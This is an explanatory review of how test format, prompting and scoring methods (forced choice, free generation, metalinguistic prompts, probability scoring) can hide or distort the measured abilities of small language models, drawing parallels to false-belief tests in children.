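# Does Instruction Following Hide What Small Language Models Can Do?

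## What does it mean for a test to hide an ability?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. By convention, small language models have up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest models have far more. Small models need less memory and computing power, so people can run them on their own machines, and developers want to know what they can do. A test score depends on whether a model can understand the instruction, find the answer, and put it in the form the scorer expects. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argued that requirements beyond the ability being tested are hardest for small models, which may then fail tests of things they can do.

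### One question in six formats

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the question "What colour is corn?", it may continue with an answer, or with "What colour is wheat?", because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Developers therefore train most models further on instructions paired with responses, sometimes adding human feedback on the model's answers, as *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes. This further training produces an instruction-tuned model. A prompt is the text that a user or evaluator gives either kind of model.

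An evaluator can let the model write an answer, or can skip the writing and read off the probabilities. For a longer text the probabilities multiply, each one conditional on the words before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In practice evaluators add the logarithms, and often average them per token when the candidate answers differ in length, since longer texts otherwise score lower merely for being longer. The corn question can take at least these forms:

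| Format | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probability scoring | "The colour of corn is" | "yellow" has a higher probability than "grey" |
| Forced choice | "What colour is corn?" | "yellow" has the highest probability among a fixed set of answers |
| Free generation | "What colour is corn?" | The text that the model writes gives yellow as the colour |
| Multiple choice by letter | The question, then "A. grey B. yellow C. pink", and a request for a letter | The model answers "B" |
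| Metalinguistic prompt, which asks for a judgement about language | "What word is most likely to come next in the following text? The colour of corn is" | The model's answer, or its most probable one, is "yellow" |
| Structured output | The question and a request to reply in JSON, a notation for data that other programs read | A program can read the reply and finds "yellow" in the right field |

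All six tests seem to measure the same piece of knowledge, yet one model can pass some and fail others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "What colour is corn?" a base model gives a probability of 30% to a line break that starts another question, 4% to "yellow" and 1% to "grey", with the rest spread over other tokens. The model passes a forced choice between the two colours because "yellow" is more probable than "grey". If it writes freely, it will probably produce something other than a colour and fail. Hu and Frank point out that forced choice and free generation use the same probabilities, but free generation also depends on the rule for picking tokens and on the right answer being probable in absolute terms. Forced choice has weaknesses too. Guessing between two options scores 50% on average, and a model can choose an option because it is a common word.

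### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips affect performance, so someone can lose track of a long sentence and still know English grammar.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can have competence without performing well, like a student who knows the material but panics in the exam. It can also perform well without competence, like a student who cheats. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for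 theIatter problem, and seldom question whether a bad score shows a lack of competence.

Researchers disagree about where in a model to look for competence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, look for it in the probabilities that a model assigns to texts, and treat the model's answers to prompts as performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) places competence in the model's internal activity, and treats direct probability scoring as a halfway point between competence and performance. Because the same probability score counts as competence in one paper and partly as performance in the other, it is safer to name the measurement than to say that a model "has the competence".

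### The same problem in children

Developmental psychologists had this argument first, about the false-belief test, their standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In one version, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she returns. Most four-year-olds correctly choose the basket, while most three-year-olds choose the box, according to *Early False-Belief Understanding* (Scott and Baillargeon, 2017). This line of work began in the early 1980s with an experiment about a boy called Maxi. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that no child aged 3 to 4 answered correctly in that experiment, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9.

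To pass, a child must also interpret the question, hold it in mind, and resist pointing to where the marble really is. Psychologists call these requirements task demands. When experimenters dropped the question and timed how long infants looked, 15-month-olds looked longer when an agent reached for the container where she had no reason to expect her toy. By 2017, more than 30 published reports had given positive results for infants and toddlers on tests without a direct question. Scott and Baillargeon conclude that children have the understanding early and that the traditional test hides it.

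Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task …*, kept the test question but reduced the task's other demands. Toddlers heard a story in which Emma leaves her apple in one of two containers and her brother takes it away, so the children did not know where it really was. Two practice questions during the story let them practice choosing between two pictures by pointing. Of 32 toddlers, 25 then pointed to the container where Emma would wrongly expect the apple. When the practice questions showed only one picture each, 19 of 32 did so, a result consistent with guessing. An evaluator of language models would want much the same design, in which the belief to be tracked stays constant and only the practice at answering changes.

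Critics suggested that the practice had just taught children to point to the apple's last location. Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon (2017) answered in *Reply to Rubio-Fernández et al* that, if so, it is unclear why practice with one picture did not teach the same habit. This is a fair answer, but it rests on the younger half of the toddlers, who fell from 13 correct out of 16 to 6 out of 16 when the practice used one picture. The older half did well with either kind of practice.

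The wider dispute remains open. Wellman, Cross and Watson, in *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (2001), pooled 178 studies and found that children went from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, across countries and across easier and harder versions of the task. They took this as evidence that children's understanding really changes, since the shift appeared even on simpler tasks. Most of the infant studies came later, and some have not held up well. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested whether 160 two-year-olds would look towards the place where a person was about to act. Only about half did, even when the prediction required no reasoning about beliefs. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found that whether a person knew something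 affected where 703 adults looked, but not where 521 toddlers looked. The study leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or failed to show it.

A test with lighter demands is not automatically more accurate, because a subject may pass it for the wrong reason and the measure itself may not work. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews the possibility that an infant might follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something", which would pass many of these tests without any grasp of belief. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

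### Difficulty is something else

A test's difficulty is how much it requires of the ability being tested, and its demands are whatever else the solver must do. Going from 7 + 5 to 4,867 + 9,354 makes an addition test more difficult. Putting 7 and 5 into a story about a farmer's crates leaves the addition unchanged but adds demands, because the solver must also find the numbers, see that the story calls for a sum, and ignore irrelevant details. Hu and Frank draw this distinction, and describe a test with fewer demands as purer rather than more lenient. They also note that a familiar setting can make a problem easier, so it's impossible to tell from the wording alone that a story will make a problem harder.

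According to Millière and Rathkopf, an extra demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. Whether a demand is independent depends on the claim being tested. For example, reading about crates is extra if the claim is that a model can add, but it is part of the ability if the claim is that the model can solve the sums that come up in a shop.

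Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a test hides an ability. Some language models did as well as people on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) but did worse once researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, inferred that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run code. A person can glance back at the shuffled alphabet and hardly notice the counting, so a demand that seems trivial to the test's designer may be what makes the model fail.

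### Three claims that people run together

The claim that instruction following hides what small models can do has at least three possible meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A test can hide an ability if its wording requires the model to follow instructions. A model might complete "The colour of corn is" correctly but fail when asked which word is most likely to come next. An evaluator can check for this by changing the wording and keeping the model the same.

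A test can also hide an ability when its required answer format competes with the task. The model may understand the question but have trouble giving the answer as a letter or as JSON. The relevant comparison is between the same model's free and formatted answers to the same question.

The last is that instruction tuning itself changes what a model can do, or what it shows. To check this, an evaluator gives the same test to a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Tuning might teach a model to cope with tests, or it might damage something the model could do before. Hu and Frank ran their experiments only on base models, so their results on wording and free generation cannot show that tuning takes anything away.

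The demand gap is the score under a low-demand format minus the score under a high-demand format. It can shrink because the high-demand score rises or because the low-demand score falls. Suppose a base model scores 80% when the evaluator reads off probabilities and 50% when the evaluator prompts it, and tuning shrinks the gap from 30 points to 5. If the new scores are 80% and 75%, the model has learned to handle the prompt. If they are 55% and 50%, the low-demand score has fallen and the prompted score hasn't improved. Anyone who reports only the gap, or only the prompted scores, could miss the difference. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* reports something like the first case for knowledge of language, with tuning leaving the internal measure nearly unchanged and improving performance on the prompted tests.

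### Masking, loss and absence

When a model fails a test, the ability may be masked (the model has it but the test does not show it), lost (an earlier version had it and later training removed it) or absent (no version ever had it).

Masking is clearest when a model fails one test and, with its parameters unchanged, passes a purer test of the same ability. Researchers can sometimes also find evidence inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned addition with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face. The network had formed a general method while answers it had memorised earlier were still interfering, and its score on new problems did not reflect this method until training had removed the memorised answers. The purer test counts as evidence only if a model can't pass it by using a shortcut. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, for instance,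 use 16 versions of each false-belief story, including some in which the character watches the object move, so a model that always chooses the original hiding place fails half of them.

To show that instruction tuning removed an ability, evaluators need a low-demand test that the base model passes and the tuned model fails. The tuned model must also keep failing after elicitation, meaning the prompts, worked examples or further training that evaluators use to bring an ability out. If a few examples in the prompt restore the score, the ability was only hidden. Recovery after further training is harder to interpret, because enough training will teach a model something new. Evaluators can compare the tuned model with a similar model that never had the ability. If the tuned model needs much less training to pass the test, some of the ability had probably survived.

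Absence is the hardest to establish. The model has to fail in every reasonable format, with no earlier version succeeding and no elicitation helping. The same formats also have to work on something the model can certainly do. The replication with two-year-olds failed this last condition. Half the children did not look ahead even when beliefs played no part, so a failure to anticipate what a mistaken person would do would have revealed nothing about beliefs. Even when all these conditions are met, the verdict is provisional. Millière and Rathkopf describe models that fail a problem when they must answer briefly but solve it when they may write out more steps first, so an evaluator who reports that an ability is absent should also report which formats and kinds of elicitation the model had.

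## Do demanding tests penalise small models more than large ones?

If a single model scores differently on two test formats, that shows only that the format affects the score. To show that demanding formats penalise small models more than large ones, researchers have to measure the difference at several model sizes and find that it shrinks as models grow.

Hu and Levy showed that the gap exists in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested six models on the same language problems, once by scoring probabilities directly and three times with differently worded metalinguistic prompts. Three were instruction-tuned Flan-T5 models with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Some problems called for the last word of a sentence, and others for the likelier of two endings,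 such as "The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or "interview". The rest tested grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one feature so that only one is grammatical, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

Direct scoring nearly always gave the best results, and direct and prompted results agreed less as the problem and the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best under a prompt phrased as an instruction. Another came from a preliminary test in Mandarin Chinese, where GPT-3.5 identified the grammatical sentence 60% of the time under direct scoring and about 80% of the time when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that having some Chinese text before the sentence helped the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English. If so, direct scoring also places a demand on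 the model, which must judge a sentence without context.

Hu and Levy concluded that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They did not examine whether the gap varies with model size.

### Thirteen base models and four abilities

Hu and Frank studied that question a year later. If small models simply knew less, they might do equally badly in every format, but if task demands hide what they know, the gap between their scores on less and more demanding tests should be large and shrink as models get bigger.

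They tested 13 base models from five families: Pythia at 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, OLMo at 1 and 7 billion, Gemma at 2 and 7 billion, Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Mistral at 7 billion. They compared forced choice with production, their term for free generation, for two abilities, and direct probability scoring with a metalinguistic prompt for the other two.

**Analogical reasoning.** The problems came from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced grids of digits modelled on a well-known visual intelligence test. The solver works out the pattern and fills in the last cell. In a simple grid the rows might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, so the answer is 6. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the other rules: a digit can stay constant, three digits can change places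 from row to row, or one row can be a logical combination of the others. Harder grids combine up to three rules, each applying to a different digit in the cell. In the production test, Hu and Frank cut off the model's text at the bracket that closes the cell and checked for the correct digits. In forced choice, they chose the listed answer whose tokens had the highest total log probability.

**Reflective reasoning** problems have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people first think the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50. In the forced-choice test, a model succeeded if it gave the correct answer a higher average log probability per token than the tempting one. In the production test, Hu and Frank read the models' answers themselves and labelled each one correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer) or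 neither.

The word prediction test used passages from LAMBADA, a collection in which predicting the final word requires the whole passage, not just the last sentence. The direct score was the log probability of the true final word after the passage. For the prompted score, the model received the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?", the passage, and then "Prediction:". This score was also the log probability of the true word, so it measured how well a model did without marking any answer right or wrong.

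**Grammaticality.** Hu and Frank used 650 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard English collection, and a second set built from materials in an earlier dispute about models' grammar. The direct test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences in each pair. The prompt contained both sentences, the question "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?", and an instruction to answer 1 or 2. Each pair appeared in both orders and accuracy was averaged over the two, so a model that always answers "1" scores exactly 50%.

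### How the gap changed with size

For the three abilities with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the demand gap in log odds. If p is the accuracy, then

log odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

demand gap = log odds(p in the low-demand format) − log odds(p in the high-demand format)

An accuracy of 50% gives log odds of 0, 80% gives 1.39 and 99% gives 4.60. For word prediction, the gap is the direct log probability minus the prompted one.

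They then fitted a regression to see whether the gap depended on size. Leaving out the terms that allow each model family its own pattern, it has this form:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × size + c × method + d × (size × method)

The coefficient b describes how scores change with size, and c describes how they differ between formats. The argument depends on d, the interaction between size and format. If d is zero, extra size raises scores equally in both formats, so the gap between them stays constant. The regression for word prediction has the same form, with log probability as the outcome.

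| Ability | High-demand test | Low-demand test | Interaction of size and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Production | Forced choice | z = 2.631, p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning | Production | Forced choice | Not significant |
| Word prediction | Metalinguistic prompt | Direct probability | t = 7.654, p = 0.005 |
| Grammaticality | Metalinguistic prompt | Direct probability | z = 1.995, p = 0.0461 |

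The gap tended to narrow with model size for all four abilities, and the interaction was significant for analogical reasoning, word prediction and grammaticality. Grammaticality would not remain significant after a simple correction for multiple testing, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests (four) and so requires a p-value below 0.0125. The other two would.

Larger models did not generally do better at reflective reasoning, and they strongly preferred the tempting but wrong answer. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred some other answer to both by a much wider margin. Their slight preference for the correct answer is weak evidence of a hidden ability to reason.

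The results also differed by model family. Pythia's gap stayed roughly flat across sizes in both comparisons of production with forced choice. On grammaticality, the gap was flat for both Pythia and OLMo, and neither family scored appreciably above 50% on the prompt at any size. Pythia accounts for five of the 13 models, more than any other family, while Mistral came in only one size, so it can't show how the gap changes within a family. Hu and Frank speculate that Pythia differs because it was trained on about 207 billion tokens, while the other families with known figures were trained on at least 2 trillion. If that's right, extra parameters don't help a model handle demanding tests unless it also gets enough training.

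They tested the effect of training on OLMo 7B using ten checkpoints, which are copies its developers saved during training. They tested only analogical reasoning and word prediction, because the finished model did poorly on the demanding versions of the other two tests. Scores on the low-demand tests rose earlier. For word prediction, the direct score quickly reached a high plateau while the prompted score kept climbing. On the digit grids, which test analogical reasoning, forced-choice accuracy improved faster than production accuracy early in training. The interaction between training and method was significant for both abilities (z = 2.639, p = 0.008 for the grids, and t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 for word prediction). An evaluator who used only the demanding tests would therefore conclude that the abilities emerged later in training.

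### A model that guesses also has a demand gap

A model with no relevant knowledge scores about 50% on a two-way forced choice, but only about 1% when it has to write a two-digit answer and produces the digits at random. The difference in chance rates alone therefore creates a demand gap of about 49 percentage points.

The usual remedy is to correct each score for chance:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

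A corrected score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. The numbers below are invented and assume that chance is 50% for forced choice and 1% for production.

| Invented model | Forced choice | Production | Gap in log odds | Gap between corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing and guesses | 50% | 1% | 4.60 | 0 |
| Knows some answers but can't produce them | 80% | 1% | 5.98 | 0.60 |
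| Knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest | 90% | 80% | 0.81 | About 0 |

Suppose the guesser is a small model and the one that knows 80% of the answers is a large model from the same family. The gap in log odds falls from 4.60 to 0.81, as Hu and Frank predicted, although neither model has a masked ability. After the correction, only the model in the middle row still has a gap.

The objection applies to analogical and reflective reasoning, where Hu and Frank computed the log odds from uncorrected accuracy. It is stronger for reflective reasoning, because the forced choice had only two options. For the digit grids, the chance of guessing correctly in forced choice is one divided by the number of listed answers. In production, random digits are right 10% of the time when the answer has one digit, 1% when it has two and 0.1% when it has three. The distortion therefore varies with the type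 of grid, and the reported accuracy averages over all the types.

The objection doesn't apply to grammaticality, because chance is 50% in both formats. A model that guessed would show no gap between them, and correcting for chance only doubles every gap measured in percentage points. The objection doesn't apply to word prediction either, since the score is the probability of the true word and there is no list of options to guess from. It applies only partly to the checkpoint results for the grids. Guessing gives forced choice an advantage, but the advantage is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain why forced-choice accuracy rose faster early in training.

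Chance correction assumes that a model picks evenly among the options when it can't solve a problem, but the reflective problems are designed to make one wrong answer attractive. A model that often picks that answer can score below 50%. Its corrected score is then negative, which doesn't make sense as an amount of ability.

### The choice of scale can create or remove the effect

Whether an interaction appears also depends on the units of measurement. *Discourse on measurement* shows that two influences whose effects on memory strength add together can appear to interact when researchers measure the probability of recall, because the relationship between strength and probability is not linear.

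The same thing can happen with models. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a small model scores 73% directly and 50% when prompted, while a large one scores 95% and 88%. The gap is 23 percentage points for the small model and 7 for the large one, but in log odds it is about 1 for both. Log odds are a sensible choice here because percentage points get squeezed together near 100%, but log odds fall without limit as accuracy approaches zero. Pythia 1B's gap on reflective reasoning was infinite, so Hu and Frank had to leave it off their graph.

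Word prediction is open to this objection even though guessing doesn't affect it. A small model might give the true word a probability of 0.20 when measured directly and 0.02 when prompted, while a large model gives it 0.50 and 0.20. The gap between direct and prompted results is then larger for the small model in log probability (2.30 versus 0.92), but larger for the large model in plain probability (0.30 versus 0.18). Both descriptions are accurate, so an evaluator who says that demands affect the small model more should say on what scale.

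*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling scores while preserving their order can remove an interaction if the lines for the two conditions on a graph do not cross, but not if they do. Finding that small models score higher with direct scoring and large models score higher with prompting would therefore be stronger evidence than finding that the gap between the two methods narrows.

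### Later tests with larger and tuned models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 base and instruction-tuned models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 English minimal pairs, using direct scoring and eight metalinguistic prompts. Models below 70 billion parameters did better under direct scoring, and models of 70 billion or more did better when prompted. This interaction between model size and method was significant (p < 0.0001), and guessing can't explain it because both methods have a chance rate of 50%. When the task was to choose the likelier next word in ordinary text, the smaller models again did better under direct scoring, while the larger ones were close to perfect under both methods. All the models, including those of 1.5 billion parameters, still beat chance on the grammar prompts.

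These results also help address the main limitation of the 2024 study, which tested only base models. That study can therefore tell us about the demands of prompts and free generation, but not about the effects of instruction tuning. Base models have not been trained specifically to answer questions, so metalinguistic prompts are especially poorly suited to testing them.

Instruction-tuned models still show the pattern. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 of them, from 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, on how emphasis changes meaning. "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" rules out other activities, while "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" rules out other days. Each of the 282 items gave a context that made one placement of the emphasis better. Direct scoring beat chance for every model and beat prompting for the smaller ones. Prompted scores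 generally improved with size.

Some of the larger models, including Gemma 4 at 12 and 31 billion parameters, did better when prompted to choose between the two sentences than when scored directly. The 31-billion model reached 95.3%, the best result for any model and method. Pasternak proposes that models seldom produce bold type or capitals unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison between them less reliable. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. Direct scores fell further than forced-choice scores, and the number of cases in which a forced-choice prompt significantly beat direct scoring rose from five to twelve.

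Direct scoring is therefore not always the low-demand test. It suits sentences that a model might plausibly write, but can understate what a model knows about unusual ones. The crossover came at 12 billion parameters for one family here and at around 70 billion in Song and colleagues' work. The tasks and model generations differ, so neither number is a general threshold. Hu and Frank use size only as a practical stand-in for capability.

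*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that direct scoring gave lower results than metalinguistic prompts for nearly all models, small and large. It tested scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". The few exceptions were among the smaller Flan-T5 models, whose scores were low anyway. Test demands can also penalise large models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared 31 models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that standard prompts understated the large models' abilities on two of five benchmarks. The paper links this to how much large models write.

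### What counts as a correct prompted answer

The closest thing to a repeat of the grammaticality test on base models comes from Ukrainian. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs, both directly and by asking which of two lettered sentences was correct. These are the results for the three families with base models in two sizes:

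| Base model | Direct | Prompted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.7% | 47.5% | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.1% | 84.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.4% | 52.8% | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.7% | 68.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63.0% | 51.9% | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.8% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

Although the gap shrinks or reverses in every family, which looks like a clean replication, the six base models in the table usually named the same letter whichever sentence it stood for. When Babarytskyi and colleagues swapped the two sentences, Gemma 3 12B chose the same sentence on only 19% of pairs, and the other five models did so on 4% or fewer.

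A model that answers "A" in both orders can still get a high score, depending on how the two results are combined. Suppose a model favours "A" by a log probability of b and the correct sentence by a smaller amount, g. When the correct sentence is A, its lead is g + b. When it is B, its lead is g − b, which is negative, so the model picks the wrong letter. Babarytskyi and colleagues average the two leads, so b cancels and the pair counts as correct. Hu and Frank average the two outcomes, one right and one wrong, so the same pair gets half a mark.

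Under Hu and Frank's scoring rule, Gemma 3 12B's prompted score would be about 60% instead of 84.6%. The model was right on every pair it answered consistently, and right in one of the two orders on every other pair. Gemma 3 1B would score about 50% under the same rule. The demand gap would then be almost the same at both sizes, about 22 points at 1 billion parameters and 20 at 12 billion. The rule might also explain the flat gaps that Hu and Frank found for Pythia and OLMo on grammaticality, since a model that answers by position scores 50% under it however much it leans towards the right sentence.

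Babarytskyi and colleagues regard Gemma's 84.6% as a by-product of the arithmetic and advise against interpreting prompted scores from models that answer so inconsistently. That may be too strict, because a constant bias towards one letter cancels out, so a score so far above 50% probably reflects something about the sentences. But that doesn't mean Gemma can answer the question, because a user who asked it once would usually get a letter that had little to do with the grammar.

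Only instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters chose the same sentence in both orders on more than 60% of pairs. No base model reached 20%, even at 12 billion parameters. Size still mattered among the tuned models, with consistency rising from 31% for Gemma 3 1B to 67% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 0% for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 66% for Qwen2.5 7B. The test used a single question template and no worked examples. Examples might have helped the base models answer in the required form.

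## Do probability scores and prompted answers measure the same ability?

A demand gap is meaningful only if both scores reflect the same ability and the probability score does so with less interference. This is a reasonable assumption for grammar and word prediction, because models learn language by predicting words. It is less reasonable for most benchmarks, which cover science, medicine or everyday knowledge, because a true sentence can be improbable.

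### Ranking statements and choosing answers

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared probability scores with prompted answers on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. They tested 95 base and instruction-tuned models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. In the prompted test, a model received the question, the lettered options and an instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct answer.

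For the other test, a separate language model turned every option into a statement. "What type of water formation is formed by clouds?" would become "The type of water formation formed by clouds is", followed by one of the answers. The model under test read each statement alone, with no question, instruction or competing options. Its answer was the statement with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

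perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(x_N | x₁ … x_N₋₁) ] )

If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means the text is more probable per token.

Small models often did much better at ranking statements than at answering the prompt, while large models did far better when prompted. Statement accuracy stayed within a fairly narrow range, improving only slowly with size and differing little between base and tuned versions, whereas prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Bondielli and colleagues show on graphs where prompting overtakes ranking, but they don't state a parameter count. Tuned models reached this point at smaller sizes than base models. Of the two science question sets, SciQ required larger models to reach it than OpenBookQA, because statement ranking already got 65% to 85% of the SciQ questions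 right and prompted accuracy had to rise further to match it.

Both tests offer the same number of options, so different chance rates can't explain the pattern. A model could still fall below chance when prompted, because a reply that repeated all the options counted as an error. Some small models may also have trouble matching an answer to its letter.

Bondielli and colleagues ran a control on 51 models with 0.135 to 67 billion parameters. They again read probabilities, but first gave each model the question and all the options. The statement scores had stayed flat as model size increased, whereas these scores rose about as steeply as prompted accuracy, with no significant difference between the slopes (p = 0.58). The difference between the two patterns therefore depends on whether the model has to choose among listed answers, and much less on whether the evaluator reads the probabilities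 or the text.

The control isn't conclusive. A non-significant difference among 51 models doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, and the two scores were only moderately correlated (0.54). The control also added the question, the instruction and the competing options at once, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

### When an 8-billion-parameter model does better with a prompt

Medical exam questions give a hint. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, collected 12,751 questions from Spanish exams for specialist training in healthcare. They prompted four instruction-tuned models to give the number of the correct option. They also scored each answer's average log probability after the question, one answer at a time. These are the English results, rounded to whole percentages:

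| Model | Prompted | Probability scoring | Advantage of prompting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 71% | 53% | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 54% | 29 |

An evaluator who assumed that probability scoring was the low-demand format would report a demand gap of minus 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Correa-Guillén and colleagues suggest that scoring each option separately prevents the model from comparing the options and eliminating bad ones. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits Bondielli and colleagues' control, in which the model did poorly when it had the question but not the options. That result suggests that the options matter more than the question.

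Elimination also makes the prompted score harder to interpret. A model may pick the right option by ruling out the others, so a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't guarantee that it could produce the right answer without the options.

### How wording affects the score

A model spreads its probability over every text that could come next, so different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" and the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, leaving less for "Whirlpool bath".

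In an invented example, the model gives "Bathtub" 30%, "A bathtub" 15%, "Puddle" 1% and "Whirlpool bath" 0.5%. If only the last two are listed as options, "Puddle" scores higher, even though baths have far more probability in total. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:".

corrected score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral lead-in)

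Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.01% after the lead-in alone and 1% when the question is included, while "Whirlpool bath" rises from 0.0005% to 0.5%. The correction selects "Whirlpool bath" because the question makes it 1,000 times as probable, compared with 100 times for "Puddle".

The correction can have a large effect on small models. On OpenBookQA, where guessing scores 25%, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 17.2% with raw probabilities and 42.8% with corrected ones. Its parameters were the same both times, and neither method required it to write text or follow an instruction, so raw probability scoring had hidden some of the model's ability. This can happen with large models too. The 175-billion-parameter version went from 33.2% to 58.0%.

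The correction doesn't always help. It lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.4% to 44.7% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the correct answers there are often stock phrases, which raw probability favors. A model can also score above chance by favoring fluent answers. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a passage, but the largest GPT-3 got 43.5% from the endings alone, compared with 25% for chance.

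To test whether competition between wordings was to blame, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a set about causes and effects. The original version compared how probable "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" were after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compared how probable "the bar closed" was after each cause. Because the scored words are now the same for every option, competition from other wordings affects all options equally. In this example, changing 3 AM to 3:30 AM lowered the log probability of the answer from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but left the reversed score at about −12.

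The effect on accuracy was much weaker. With raw probabilities, four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models improved after the reversal, by at most 4 points, while one stayed the same and three got slightly worse. Competition clearly changes scores, but this result only weakly supports Holtzman and colleagues' view that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do worse than corrected ones.

According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition can't change the answer if the total probability of texts outside the list is smaller than the top option's lead over the second. If the top two options have 60% and 25%, and texts outside the list have 10%, the top option's 35-point lead is safe however that 10% is divided among the options. The bath example doesn't meet this condition, because the lead is half a percentage point and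 nearly all the probability lies outside the list.

### Length and small margins

Averaging over tokens, as perplexity does, can favour a long answer that is hard to start but easy to finish. Take "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" and "The capital of Vietnam is Ho Chi Minh City", and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token. The log probabilities are invented:

| Ending | First five words | Ending | Total | Tokens | Perplexity |
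|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | −10 | −0.5 | −10.5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | −10 | −3.4 | −13.4 | 9 | 4.4 |

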